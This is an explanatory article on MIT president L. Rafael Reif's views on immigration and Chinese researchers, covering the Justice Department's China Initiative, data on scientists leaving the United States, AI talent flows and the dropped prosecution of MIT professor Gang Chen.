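# L. Rafael Reif on immigration, Chinese researchers and the China Initiative

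## Reif, MIT and the start of the China Initiative, to early 2019

L. Rafael Reif is an electrical engineer who was president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from July 2012 to December 2022. In the later years of his presidency, US officials became convinced that China was using American universities and companies to acquire technology. In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme of investigations and prosecutions against economic espionage and technology theft linked to China. Reif accepted that such theft happened and wanted the government to act against it. But in a June 2019 letter he warned that researchers of Chinese descent were coming under unfounded suspicion, and in 2021 he supported Gang Chen, an MIT professor whom the government was prosecuting.

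Reif is an immigrant and the son of refugees. His parents were Ukrainian Jews who fled Europe in the late 1930s and reached Venezuela by way of Ecuador and Colombia, according to *The engineer who opened doors*, a profile by Dizikes from the end of his presidency. The youngest of four brothers, he grew up speaking Yiddish and Spanish. Reif (2016) recalled in *The power of inspiration* that the government shut his first university in Caracas after student riots, and that he tutored high school students for two years while he waited for it to reopen. He took his engineering degree elsewhere in 1973. He came to the United States in 1974 for graduate study at Stanford, with so little English that he wrote down the sounds he heard in lectures and tried to decipher them at home, according to IQ Latino's *Rafael Reif, the Venezuelan-American who presides over one of the top universities*. He meant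 to return to Venezuela and was already packing in 1979 when MIT recruited him. He joined its faculty in 1980 and became an authority on making semiconductors. MIT's *L. Rafael Reif Full Biography* lists him as an inventor on 15 patents. He ran the university's electrical engineering and computer science department before serving as provost, its chief academic officer, from 2005 to 2012. As president, he took public positions on immigration before the dispute over Chinese researchers began, most visibly against the 2017 ban on travel from seven largely Muslim countries.

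### Open research and the people who do it

Most science at American universities is fundamental research, and a Cold War directive still governs how secret it may be. President Ronald Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD 189), formally titled *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, in September 1985. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". The definition excludes proprietary research, as well as industrial design and production.

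Under the policy, a federal agency must decide before awarding a grant whether the results will need protection. If so, the agency classifies the work. Otherwise, nobody may restrict how the researchers conduct or report it, except where a statute provides otherwise. In practice, the main exception is export controls, the legal limits on sending sensitive goods or technical information to foreign countries or foreign persons. Academics greeted the directive with relief, but a contemporary article, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, warned that the text and its cover memorandum contained a loophole through which the administration could still exert control.

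Reagan's officials described university and federal laboratory science as a small but significant target of Eastern Bloc intelligence. They also relied on a National Academy of Sciences study led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, which found that the Soviet Union had obtained a good deal of American technology but that open scientific communication had contributed little to the loss. That finding implied that secrecy across the universities would have harmed American science more than it harmed the Soviet Union. Much of the later argument was about whether the same holds for China, which sends far more students and has far more industry ready to use what they learn.

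MIT separated open and classified research by location. In 2002 a faculty committee reviewed the university's policy after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It recommended that nobody carry out classified research on campus and that no student need a security clearance for a thesis, according to MIT News' *MIT panel urges off-campus sites for classified research*. The committee objected partly because secret projects would create two classes of people on campus, those with clearances and those without. It also held that any foreigner the government had granted a visa should have access to the courses, research and publications generally available there.

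MIT does its classified research at Lincoln Laboratory, an off-campus centre that it runs for the federal government and that developed missile defences during the Cold War. Under MIT's *Working with Lincoln Laboratory*, only US citizens and other authorised US persons may do research there. These rules can exclude students and postdocs and limit publication. Some campus laboratories also have national security sponsors, but their work is unclassified. A doctoral student from Shanghai can therefore join a military-funded project on campus, subject to export controls, but not a classified one at Lincoln. This arrangement keeps state secrets away from the campus, but it gives less protection to the unpublished data, samples and unpatented inventions found in any laboratory.

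Many people work under these rules. *University Engagement with China* (Lester, Tsai and colleagues, 2022), a study that Reif commissioned, reports that in the academic year 2021–22 MIT had 816 graduate students from China, 11.2% of its graduate enrolment, and 264 postdocs from China, 19% of the total. It also had 71 undergraduates from China and 49 faculty members originally from China, a little under 5% of the faculty. Most of these 1,200 people were graduate students and postdocs, who do much of the daily work of research.

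These figures come from three years after the Initiative began. They are a count of people who could come under suspicion, not of those whom investigators questioned. Even for that purpose they are too low, because they leave out research staff who are neither postdocs nor faculty, and Americans of Chinese descent born in the United States.

### The FBI director's warning

On 13 February 2018, FBI director Christopher Wray testified before the Senate Intelligence Committee. Senator Marco Rubio asked him about the counterintelligence risk from Chinese students, particularly those in advanced science and mathematics programmes. According to the transcript, *Open Hearing* (2018), Wray replied that almost every FBI field office was seeing "nontraditional collectors", meaning people who gather information for a foreign state without being professional spies. He said they included professors and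 scientists as well as students, and that they were in both small and large cities and "across basically every discipline".

He then said the "level of naivete" in universities "creates its own issues". He said China was exploiting an open research environment that Americans rightly revered. He called China a "whole of society" threat that needed a whole-of-society response, by which he meant raising awareness in universities and companies as well as in the intelligence agencies. In July he told an Aspen audience that China was in many ways the broadest counterintelligence threat, a remark recorded in Duke University's *What the FBI Director told me universities should do to protect against* (2018).

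There was a serious argument that scientific openness assumes the other side is open too. *Fox in the Henhouse*, a 2025 investigation of research ties with China by the House Select Committee on the CCP, argued that openness among democracies rests on reciprocal trust, whereas Chinese institutions work under a state that directs research towards military and economic goals. Lester and colleagues favoured continued engagement but conceded much of this argument. They accepted that the Chinese government had systematically used American universities to catch up in fields where it lagged, and that the asymmetry between the two systems created new risks.

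They disagreed about the remedy. They argued that most of the knowledge had reached China openly, through classes, publications and joint work, and that the small number of known university cases suggested illicit transfer had been a minor channel. That inference is reasonable but uncertain, because successful theft may never be discovered. Wray was speaking in an open session and gave no numbers. Asked about people of one nationality, he gave a description broad enough to fit any laboratory in the country. A professor who took it seriously would have concluded that the danger was everywhere without learning much about how to recognise it.

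### Reif's case against relying on defence

Reif set out his view of competition with China in a *New York Times* article in August 2018, three months before the Justice Department launched the China Initiative. In passages that appear in MIT News' *President Reif urges “farsighted national strategy” to address China competition*, he wrote that strong and decisive action against industrial espionage and intellectual property theft was essential. But he warned that Washington might mistake such action for a strategy.

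Reif thought China no longer prospered mainly by copying, so even a fully effective campaign against theft would not stop its rise or restore the United States to unquestioned leadership. *MIT president urges U.S. to not merely react to China* (Nelson, 2018) lists his examples. The internet company Alibaba was competing with Google in quantum computing. Huawei, the telecommunications manufacturer, led in 5G mobile networks and was spending two and a half times as much on research and development as Nokia and Ericsson. Chinese engineers had designed and built the fastest train in regular service, and the government had a plan, Made in China 2025, for leadership in advanced manufacturing. Without an urgent American response, Reif expected China to become the most advanced technological nation "in not much more than a decade".

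He thought the United States could stay ahead through its own research. He asked for stable, multi-year funding for artificial intelligence, partnerships between universities and government on early-stage work, and efforts to develop talent at home and welcome it from abroad. In the best-known line, near the end, he wrote that if Americans only tried to "double-lock all our doors", they would lock themselves "into mediocrity". *China's Challenge Is America's Opportunity*, a summary from the Association of American Universities, also includes this passage. Reif wanted the country to respect China as a rising competitor from which it could learn.

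Spending figures support the first half of this argument. Lester and colleagues cite data from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development showing that China's spending on research and development rose from 41% of the American total in 2009 to 84% in 2019. A country investing on that scale will develop new technology whether or not it also steals some. But the figures don't measure how much of China's progress depended on technology taken from others, and a supporter of tougher enforcement could fairly answer that slowing a rival is worthwhile even if the rival can't be stopped. Reif's argument is compatible with that answer, because he claimed only that defence alone would fail.

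He also had an interest in the outcome, since the federal government pays for much of MIT's research and he was asking it to fund more university research. That is a reason to check his argument against outside evidence, as with the spending figures, though it does not make the argument wrong. His point about foreign talent mattered most for what followed. If the American lead depends on attracting researchers from around the world, including China, then defending it in ways that frighten them away weakens it.

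### What the Justice Department announced

Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative on 1 November 2018 and gave his reasons in a speech, *New Initiative to Combat Chinese Economic Espionage* (2018). He said China had broken its 2015 promise not to target American companies for economic gain. The Justice Department had charged nobody with spying for China from 2013 to 2016 but had charged three people since the start of 2017, and it was pursuing five further cases of trade secret theft for the Chinese government's benefit. Sessions took this as proof that the espionage was growing rapidly, though numbers this small could equally reflect prosecutors looking harder for it.

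The case he announced that day was strong and did not involve universities. A grand jury had indicted a Chinese state-owned company, a Taiwanese company and three people over an alleged scheme to steal memory-chip secrets worth up to $8.75 billion from Micron, an Idaho manufacturer. The Taiwanese company, United Microelectronics, later pleaded guilty to trade secret theft and agreed to pay a $60 million fine.

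The plan also covered universities. Sessions said that Chinese espionage now reached research laboratories and campuses as well as defence and intelligence agencies. The Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Session’s China Initiative Fact Sheet* (2018) listed ten goals, most of them about trade secrets, foreign investment, supply chains, lobbying and bribery. The second was to develop an enforcement strategy for "non-traditional collectors", a category Wray had used in February, such as researchers in laboratories and universities. The department described them as people co-opted into "transferring technology contrary to U.S. interests". It put five US attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors of their districts, into the working group. One was Andrew Lelling of Massachusetts, whose district includes MIT.

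None of the ten goals mentioned researchers who failed to report foreign funding or appointments. Such cases still became the programme's main work at universities, partly for legal reasons. Economic espionage, as the department uses the term, is the theft of a trade secret for the benefit of a foreign government. A scientist doing fundamental research intends to publish the results, so there may be no trade secret to steal. It was also not a crime in itself to join a talent recruitment programme, which pays researchers abroad to move to a country's institutions or work for them part-time. Adam Hickey, a senior official in the department's National Security Division, acknowledged both points in *The China Initiative* (2020), the Department of Justice's review of the programme's first two years.

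Prosecutors could, however, charge a researcher with lying about such ties. The department argued that concealment deprives universities and funding agencies of the chance to check for conflicts. It had reason to think the conflicts were real, because recruits to Chinese programmes generally signed contracts that obliged them to produce research, publish it in the name of the Chinese institution, let that institution claim the intellectual property, and recruit others. In return they might receive high pay and a purpose-built laboratory. An American agency funding the same scientist would want to know this, even if every result later appeared in a journal.

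In November 2020 the department reported that over the previous year it had charged ten academics with offences such as fraud, false statements, tax violations and smuggling, and had won three convictions so far. It had brought three economic espionage cases in total that year. It had also accused six people studying in the United States of hiding links to Chinese military institutes when they applied for visas. Prosecutors said one of them had orders to observe an American laboratory so that China could reproduce its work.

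Dishonesty to a funding agency is an offence, but a researcher can commit it without passing anything to China. Grouping it with spying made it hard for the public to tell the two apart. In a study in the *William & Mary Law Review*, Rowe found that prosecutors had charged none of the professors with economic espionage, although almost all of them were convicted of some crime. The Justice Department dropped the programme in 2022, by which time at least 20 academic researchers had faced charges, according to KSL's *Justice Department to end Trump-era program targeting threats posed by China*.

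In April 2019 MIT ended its funding ties with Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese telecommunications company, because of federal investigations into both, the South China Morning Post reported in *MIT president criticises Washington for ‘unfounded suspicions’ about Chinese academics*. The same year MIT introduced an elevated-risk review for proposed projects with China and certain other countries. Reif was already restricting some of MIT's dealings with Chinese institutions when he wrote to the university that June about the treatment of Chinese people.

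## The letter of June 2019 and the evidence for its warning

Reif sent his letter *Immigration is a kind of oxygen* to the MIT community on 25 June 2019. He began with US officials' concerns about alleged cases of academic espionage, which they linked to a systematic Chinese effort to acquire advanced technology. Reif wrote that, as head of an institution that includes Lincoln Laboratory, he "could not take national security more seriously", and that MIT had prudent policies against such breaches.

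Reif accepted that small numbers of researchers of Chinese background might have acted in bad faith, but called them "the exception and very far from the rule". He wrote that faculty, postdocs, staff and students were telling him that government agencies made them feel scrutinised and stigmatised "because of their Chinese ethnicity alone". He warned against creating "a toxic atmosphere of unfounded suspicion and fear". The South China Morning Post reported that he had accused Washington of already creating such an atmosphere, which goes slightly further than what he wrote.

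Reif wrote that his colleagues' distress, long visa delays, and harsh rhetoric about immigrants and minorities together signaled to the world that the United States was "closing the door". He expected "serious long-term costs for the nation and for MIT", but did not say what these would be or when they would come.

Reif's main example was the architect I.M. Pei, who had died that May at 102. Pei grew up in Shanghai and Hong Kong, came to the United States at 17 to study, and graduated from MIT in 1940. He said he stayed conscious of his Chinese roots all his life, yet the Boston Globe called him the most prominent American architect of his generation. Reif wrote that all of this could be true at the same time, answering the suspicion that attachment to China must weaken loyalty to the United States.

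The letter ends by comparing immigration to oxygen. Reif thought immigration renewed the country as new students renew a university every autumn, with each wave "reenergizing the body as a whole". If so, keeping immigrants out would hurt Americans as well as the immigrants. The letter does not mention the China Initiative, artificial intelligence or the FBI director's warning of the previous year.

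### Grounds and reactions

Reif's claim that offenders were rare fits the known cases. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) report in *Caught in the Crossfire* that about 150 academic scientists were openly investigated under the Initiative and two dozen were prosecuted. By comparison, students from China earned 5,730 science and engineering doctorates at American universities in 2020 alone. Thorp (2022), the editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, wrote in the editorial *The China Initiative must end* that the programme had produced very little evidence, if any, of trade secrets reaching China prematurely.

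There was less evidence of harm at MIT in 2019. Richard Lester, the associate provost who later co-wrote MIT's study of its ties with China, told the student newspaper, The Tech, that no single event had prompted the letter and that concerns "had been brewing for a while". According to the newspaper's article, *Reif emphasizes the value of immigrants*, he knew of no faculty member whom these problems had directly affected, and the number of students coming from China had not fallen. Reif was therefore reporting what people felt and predicting what might follow. Monica Bertagnolli, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), later acknowledged part of the complaint. *Pandora's Box*, an editorial on the politicisation of health research, quotes her as conceding that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers.

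The Rockland County Times' *Immigration is a Kind of Oxygen, a Message from MIT's president* (2019) reprinted the letter and called its wisdom self-evident. A commentary in the South China Morning Post that summer made the same prediction, citing Qian Xuesen, an MIT-educated professor at Caltech who returned to China after persecution in the McCarthy era and became the father of its rocket programme.

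The blogger Philip Greenspun objected that Reif had moved from elite researchers to immigrants in general. He remarked sarcastically that the people then crossing the border to claim asylum must be brilliant architects and future engineers, and then quoted the passage on Pei. One of his readers complained that Reif "generalizes from one individual experience to all experiences".

The objection is partly right. Reif's examples are Pei, himself and his MIT colleagues, all highly selected people, and they cannot show that every wave of immigration energises a country. But he did not use them to defend any particular border policy, and he wrote that there was room for "a wide range of serious positions" on security and on managing the immigration system. He claims more in his closing image than his evidence supports, but his warning about researchers doesn't depend on that claim.

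### From foreign students to a brain drain

Reif's later articles kept mostly to students and scientists, which made his argument easier to test. In January 2018 he had already said, in IndustryWeek's *MIT President Says Immigrant Travel Ban Will Hurt US Economy* (2018), that "there are opportunities elsewhere" for talented people. In July 2020 immigration authorities issued guidance that could have kept hundreds of thousands of foreign students from studying in the United States if their universities taught remotely that autumn. MIT and Harvard sued, and the government withdrew the guidance on 14 July. Reif's response appeared in the *New York Times* that evening.

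Reif called it "self-defeating" to signal that foreign students should stay away. He wrote that the Boston Red Sox do not limit themselves to players born in Boston, because a larger pool contains more exceptional players and rival teams sign the ones you turn away. In *I'm the President of M.I.T. America Needs Foreign Students* (2020), he also recalled Chinese leaders telling him that America's mixed population drew the best people from everywhere to work together, and that China found this much harder. He cited data that 83% of PhD students from China were still in the United States five years after finishing. He accepted that the government must screen visa applicants and wanted more Americans to train in science, according to MIT News' *International scholars are vital to American innovation and competitiveness*.

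By 2025, Reif thought the losses had begun. In *America's Coming Brain Drain*, an essay published that year in *Foreign Affairs*, he argued that the United States had long attracted skilled people from abroad, and that the second Trump administration was reversing that flow by cutting research funds and revoking student visas. International students earned 64% of American doctorates in computer and information sciences, 57% in engineering, and 54% in mathematics and statistics. More than three in four doctoral graduates from China intended to stay in the United States.

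This time he named the China Initiative. He wrote that it had unfairly targeted academics of Chinese descent and that Chinese-born scientists had begun leaving during the first Trump administration. He said the exodus was now accelerating in fields including AI. He cited a *Nature* poll in which three-quarters of the researchers who responded in the United States were considering leaving. Many people who consider leaving never go, and those most unhappy with the administration had more reason to answer the poll.

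That month, in NPR's *Former MIT President Says Trump's Immigration Policies Are Hurting Innovation* (2025), an interviewer asked Reif whether he would advise a young Venezuelan engineer to come to the United States. Reif said he hoped the administration would change course, but if it dismantled the whole system within three years, "how could I recommend someone to come here?"

Reif's *America Is Losing the Innovation Race* (April 2026) reports that China awarded more than 53,000 science and engineering doctorates in 2022 and the United States fewer than 45,000. The United States has, as he notes, less than a quarter of China's population, so it still trained over three times as many per head. He sensibly concludes that a smaller country can match a larger one only by recruiting abroad. As evidence of departures, he cites a CNN count of at least 85 researchers who had left for Chinese institutions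 since the start of 2024, and an analysis of AI researchers by The Economist.

### Fear among scientists of Chinese origin

The best-known test of Reif's warning is the survey that Xie and colleagues designed for the Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group formed in response to the Gang Chen case. Between December 2021 and March 2022, 1,304 faculty members of Chinese origin answered it online. The forum distributed the survey through its own members and 11 Chinese-American professional associations. Nobody knows how many people received it, so the response rate is unknown.

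Of those who answered, 35% felt unwelcome in the United States, 42% were afraid to conduct research and 65% worried about collaborating with China. The most frequently quoted figure, that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, combines 51% who felt unsafe with 21% who were unsure. Some 61% had thought about leaving the country, and 45% of those who had ever held federal grants had considered avoiding new applications. Most of those avoiding grants feared legal liability for mistakes on forms. Yet 89% of all respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

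Xie and colleagues warn that the results probably exaggerate the Initiative's effect, because people it had hurt were more likely to take part and respondents knew the survey's purpose. Two other surveys in 2021 had similar results. In one, 59% of 295 respondents at five universities did not feel safe. In the other, 42% of respondents with Chinese surnames said that FBI investigations or the Initiative had affected their plans to stay. This agreement supports the findings, but all three surveys relied on volunteers and could share the same bias. Even if the true figure were much lower, thousands of scientists would have been anxious about ordinary academic work, as Reif had described.

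The causes are harder to separate, because respondents who felt unsafe blamed government investigations (67%) and anti-Asian violence (65%) about equally. Fear strongly predicted thoughts of moving abroad, but once the researchers controlled for fear, an inquiry about disclosures from the respondent's own university did not predict them. People may have been reacting more to prosecutions they read about than to anything that had happened to them.

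### How many left

Xie and colleagues also used publication records to find scientists with Chinese surnames who had begun their careers in the United States and later published only from China. The table gives their counts at three-year intervals, with totals and growth rates calculated from those counts.

| Year | Engineering and computer science | Mathematics and physical science | Life science | Social science and other | Total | Growth over three years |
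|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 85 | 193 | 192 | 20 | 490 | – |
| 2015 | 110 | 279 | 294 | 32 | 715 | 46% |
| 2018 | 196 | 416 | 393 | 57 | 1,062 | 49% |
| 2021 | 298 | 639 | 478 | 75 | 1,490 | 40% |

Xie and colleagues say the trend accelerated after 2018. It did in absolute numbers, but the percentage growth in departures was no higher after the Initiative began than before. Reif's statement that the exodus began under the first Trump administration is wrong, because departures to China more than doubled between 2010 and 2016. The pandemic made travel to China very difficult in 2020 and 2021, and growth might have slowed without pressure from Washington. The Initiative may therefore still have contributed, but the counts alone cannot show how much.

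*Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary by the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions of the published version of the same research, gives a more dramatic figure, a 75% rise in departures after the Initiative started. That figure includes people who moved to any country. There were 900 such departures in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021, of which 67% were to mainland China or Hong Kong. The 85 departures that Reif cited in 2026 are so few by comparison that they can only be the moves that attracted attention.

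More recent research finds the same long rise. Ru and colleagues used elite journals in chemistry, physics and the life sciences to count scientists moving to China from anywhere in the world. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, a summary from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reports that the number grew from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. It also reports that roughly 83% of Chinese doctoral graduates were still in the United States after five years as of 2023, down from over 90% for those who graduated in the early 2000s. Reif had quoted 83% in 2020, so this measure had barely changed since then. However, it lags, because the people it covered in 2023 had graduated around 2018.

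*A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed graduates of all nationalities who remained active in research. About 10% left the United States within five years and 25% within 15, rates that had been broadly stable for decades. For doctorates related to AI, the 15-year figure was between 20% and 30%. When these scientists leave, America loses some, but far from all, of the benefit of their research. American patents account for about 70% of worldwide patent citations to the work they published before leaving and 50% of those to their later work, while the destination country's share rises from 2% to 10%. The 15-year rates cover only people who graduated by 2009, so they are weak evidence about graduates deciding now whether to stay.

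### Where Chinese AI researchers work

In his 2026 essay, Reif wrote that only a third of researchers with Chinese first degrees at the world's leading AI conference, NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), had remained in China in 2019, but more than two-thirds did in 2025. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* gives The Economist's 2025 figure as nearly 70%. It adds that half of the presenting researchers had started out in China, up from 29% in 2019.

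The 2019 figures match those in MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), a study of researchers whose papers NeurIPS had accepted. MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank, found that 34% of those with first degrees from China were in China and 56% were in the United States. Of those who had done graduate work in the United States, 88% had stayed there.

The change is stronger evidence of growth in China than of the brain drain Reif cites it to show. Out of every 100 researchers at the 2019 conference, about 29 had started in China, of whom 10 still worked there and 19 worked abroad. In 2025 about 50 had started in China, with 35 working there and 15 abroad. As a share of the conference, the group abroad shrank slightly while the group in China more than tripled, and most of that increase would have happened even if nobody had left America.

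Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) provide the most direct check in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, because they traced people from MacroPolo's own sample. Of 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, ten had gone to Chinese institutions and three to other countries. So these researchers did not return to China in large numbers, despite the Initiative, the pandemic and years of worsening relations. The few who left could still matter a great deal. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the strongest that anyone can download.

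Sheehan and Zhuang were more worried about new arrivals, and later figures support their concern. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of top AI researchers working in China rose from 27.1% to 40.6%, while the share in the United States fell from 46.4% to 34.2%, according to a study by the think tank Carnegie China reported in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports that annual arrivals of AI researchers and developers in the United States have fallen 89% since 2017. The institute still ranks the United States first for AI talent overall, but its ranking covers a much wider group than Carnegie's study, so the two results are compatible.

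China has not attracted foreigners in the way Reif said America did. In 2025 there were 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States for every researcher who had gone the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). China has gained mainly by educating and keeping its own people.

### American policy and Chinese opportunity

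Much of that gain would probably have come under any American policy. Hsiao (2026), in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, describes research from Stanford and the Hoover Institution showing that China now produces leading AI researchers who have never trained, worked or published abroad. Sheehan and Zhuang write that ambitious researchers who can choose where to work now have many chances to work at the front of the field in China, compared with few five or ten years earlier.

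Pay explains less of the return to China, because Silicon Valley packages are often double or triple those at China's big technology firms, according to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026). Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the magazine that returnees also face political constraints and that some lose international collaborators. Those who return usually have other reasons, such as larger research budgets, work they find interesting, or the barriers to promotion that many Chinese professionals meet in America.

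The effect of American policy is clearer in the work of scientists who stayed. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* examines what happened after the NIH began investigating its grantees' foreign ties. Scientists who had previously collaborated with China later published less in the life sciences, and their publications had less impact. Most of the 12 scientists interviewed said the investigations had harmed their research, and two had lost their NIH funding for several years. This is the kind of harm Reif predicted, and it occurred without anyone emigrating.

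The timing also suggests that policy caused the drop in newcomers. Stanford HAI found that the inflow of AI researchers and developers fell 80% in the most recent year. Since the overall drop was 89%, the inflow had fallen only about 45% over all the years before that. Chinese universities improved gradually, so they cannot explain such a sudden fall, particularly in a figure that covers every nationality. The second Trump administration's tighter visa rules and research cuts are a more likely cause. The China Initiative had ended three years before that administration took office.

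## The prosecution of Gang Chen and Reif's response, 2021 to 2022

Gang Chen, an MIT mechanical engineer, studies how heat moves through materials, work that could one day turn heat from car exhaust into electricity. He grew up in China, moved to the United States at 25 and became a citizen in 2000. On 22 January 2020, seven months after Reif's letter on immigration, border officers detained him at Boston's Logan Airport as he returned from China, Egypt and Morocco. They questioned him for two or three hours, and he balked only when they asked for the passwords to his devices. Chen described this two years later in a New York Times interview, which also ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *‘In the end, you’re treated like a spy,’ says MIT scientist*.

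The officers found his answers curt and evasive. When they asked about the focus of a collaboration in China, he replied with words to the effect that "a collaboration is a collaboration", according to an agent's affidavit described in The Tech's *Mechanical engineering professor Gang Chen arrested on grant fraud charge*. MIT then provided him with an outside lawyer, the former prosecutor Robert Fisher, who met him eight times over the following year. Chen had little fear of being charged. In December 2020 a prosecutor told MIT and his lawyers that no indictment was imminent, according to *We Are All Gang Chen*, Chen's slides for a talk he gave after the case.

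### The arrest and the charges

At 6:30 on the morning of 14 January 2021, between 10 and 20 federal agents came to Chen's house and led him away in handcuffs. The criminal complaint charged him with wire fraud, failing to report a foreign bank account and making a false statement in a tax return. A grand jury indicted him on 19 January, President Trump's last full day in office, on two counts of wire fraud and one count of each of the other two offences.

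The fraud charges concerned $2.7 million in Department of Energy grants. In *MIT Professor Arrested and Charged with Grant Fraud*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts said Chen had held posts with Chinese government bodies since 2012, often for pay, and had concealed them when he applied to the department in 2017. The alleged posts included advising the Chinese government as an "overseas expert" at the request of its New York consulate and belonging to at least two talent recruitment programmes. The office also put the foreign money he had received since 2013 at about $29 million, with $19 million of it coming from a university in Shenzhen, the Southern University of Science and Technology (SUSTech). The tax and account charges concerned a Chinese bank account that held more than $10,000 in 2018.

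The office quoted a 2016 email from Chen to himself as evidence of his motives. It included "promote chinese collaboration" and referred to China's economy as "our economy". His lawyers answered that the email was notes on someone else's lecture, and that prosecutors had left out the ending, which made this clear.

Andrew Lelling, the US attorney who had helped set up the China Initiative, announced the charges. He said it was legal to collaborate with foreign researchers but illegal to lie about it. He also said the allegations implied that the case was "not just about greed, but about loyalty to China", according to *MIT Resolution to Show Appreciation for Professor Gang Chen*, a chronology by APA Justice, which campaigns for Asian American scientists. None of the charges alleged disloyalty, spying or the transfer of any secret. Chen's lawyers asked the court to sanction Lelling for these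 remarks but lost.

### Why the case failed

To prove wire fraud, prosecutors must show that a falsehood was material, meaning it could have influenced the decision of the person deceived. An applicant therefore does not commit wire fraud by leaving out information that the agency did not ask for and that would not have affected its decision.

The agent's affidavit said Energy Department officials had confirmed that Chen had to disclose his positions. But a senior official who was an authority on the grant forms later told prosecutors that the 2017 form did not require this, according to The China Project's *U.S. drops ‘China Initiative’ case against MIT professor* (2022). An Energy Department official also told them that the department would probably have awarded the grant anyway. The department began asking for more information about foreign connections in 2017, according to the Wall Street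 Journal report carried by Fox Business as *US dismisses criminal charges against MIT professor accused of hiding China ties*. Prosecutors had in effect applied a later standard to an earlier form. The first officials' different answer remains unexplained, but investigators should have settled the point before arresting Chen.

Prosecutors had already offered Chen a deferred prosecution agreement in September 2021. They would have dropped the charges if he acknowledged some links to China, none of them illegal. Fisher called such offers "very, very rare" and warned Chen how crushing a guilty verdict would be. Chen refused because he thought a deal would leave doubts about his innocence and feared that prosecutors would question him about his colleagues.

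On 20 January 2022 the government asked the court to dismiss the whole case, and the judge agreed. Lelling's successor, Rachael Rollins, said her office had new information on whether the alleged omissions were material and could "no longer meet our burden of proof at trial" (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, *Statement from U.S. Attorney Rachael S. Rollins*, 2022). She gave no separate reason for dropping the account and tax charges. Fisher said Chen had committed none of the offences, had never joined a talent programme and had disclosed everything he was supposed to.

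### Reif's three messages

On the day of the arrest, Reif wrote to the MIT community. His letter, *Distressing news about Professor Gang Chen* (Reif, 2021), called the news "surprising, deeply distressing and hard to understand" for those who knew Chen, and said that any such charge was "a matter of great seriousness and concern". MIT's official statement, printed below the letter, described Chen as highly respected and said the university took seriously concerns about improper influence in American research. Neither text questioned the charges, so a reader could have taken both messages as sympathy for a colleague who might well be guilty.

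The faculty were blunter. Yoel Fink, a professor of materials science, organised a letter that reached Reif on 21 January with more than 100 signatures. The count rose to about 170 a week later, according to Chemistry World, and eventually passed 200. Fink kept the names confidential because some signers feared retribution. The signers objected that the complaint "vilifies what would be considered normal academic and research activities". Chen's alleged misdeeds included recommending students and advising a university, which senior scientists routinely do. They urged MIT to stand "forthrightly, proudly and energetically" behind him.

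The letter also disputed that Chen had received the $29 million. Its signers understood that the money had gone to MIT and that MIT's leadership had approved the partnership with SUSTech.

Reif confirmed the second point the next day in *Letter to the community re. SUSTECH Relationship and Professor Chen* (Reif, 2021). He declined to discuss the specifics of the case but explained MIT's 2018 agreement with SUSTech, which created joint centres for mechanical engineering. Chen was the first MIT faculty director, but Reif wrote that the collaboration was "a departmental one" rather than an individual one. SUSTech was to pay MIT $25 million over five years, of which $19 million was for joint research and education and $6 million was a gift towards building renovations and a graduate fellowship. MIT had so far received about half the total and had spread it among several professors, fellowships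 and running costs.

Reif's letter seriously damaged the public case against Chen. The government's $19 million matches the part of the agreement set aside for research and education, but MIT was the recipient and much of the money had not yet arrived. According to Chen's slides, an agent told his wife during the arrest that Chen had taken $19 million. She asked where it was, and the agent answered, "the money is at MIT". In the letter, Reif did not account for the remaining $10 million in the government's figure, and he did not address the positions Chen had supposedly hidden or the legal question of disclosure.

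In the same letter, Reif addressed people of Chinese descent at MIT. He acknowledged "a growing atmosphere of mistrust and suspicion" and, as he had in 2019, called them essential members of the community. He also said that MIT took national security and the risk of foreign influence on research seriously.

His third message came a year later, on the day the government moved to drop the case. Reif (2022), in *Welcome news re. Professor Gang Chen*, described the anguish of Chen's family and the distress of people of Chinese descent "across MIT and elsewhere". He welcomed "a just outcome of a damaging process" and wrote of "having had faith in Gang from the beginning". In January 2021 he had publicly expressed respect and concern for Chen, but had not said that he believed him.

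### How far the support went

MIT helped Chen most by finding him a lawyer a year before his arrest and paying for his defence until the case ended. According to the South China Morning Post's *US drops charges against Gang Chen*, MIT also petitioned the government on his behalf, and legal analysts thought its support had probably contributed to the dismissal. The money mattered because a defendant who must pay his own lawyers has a strong reason to accept a deal, even if he is innocent.

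Other institutions did much less for their researchers. Harvard did not pay for the defence of Charles Lieber, a chemist charged with hiding his ties to China, and Massachusetts' highest court ruled that it did not have to. The Cleveland Clinic fired Qing Wang immediately after his arrest. The University of Tennessee fired Anming Hu when he could not renew his work authorisation, according to *US Research Security Campaign Under Strain as Cases Falter* (Thomas, 2022), an American Institute of Physics article.

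Chen praised the university. One of his slides reads "MIT Saved Me!" and another line calls him "the luckiest among the unlucky ones". But MIT also placed him on paid leave, which kept him off campus and out of contact with its employees. His projects faltered, and as his researchers moved to other groups, his own shrank from 15 students and postdocs to three.

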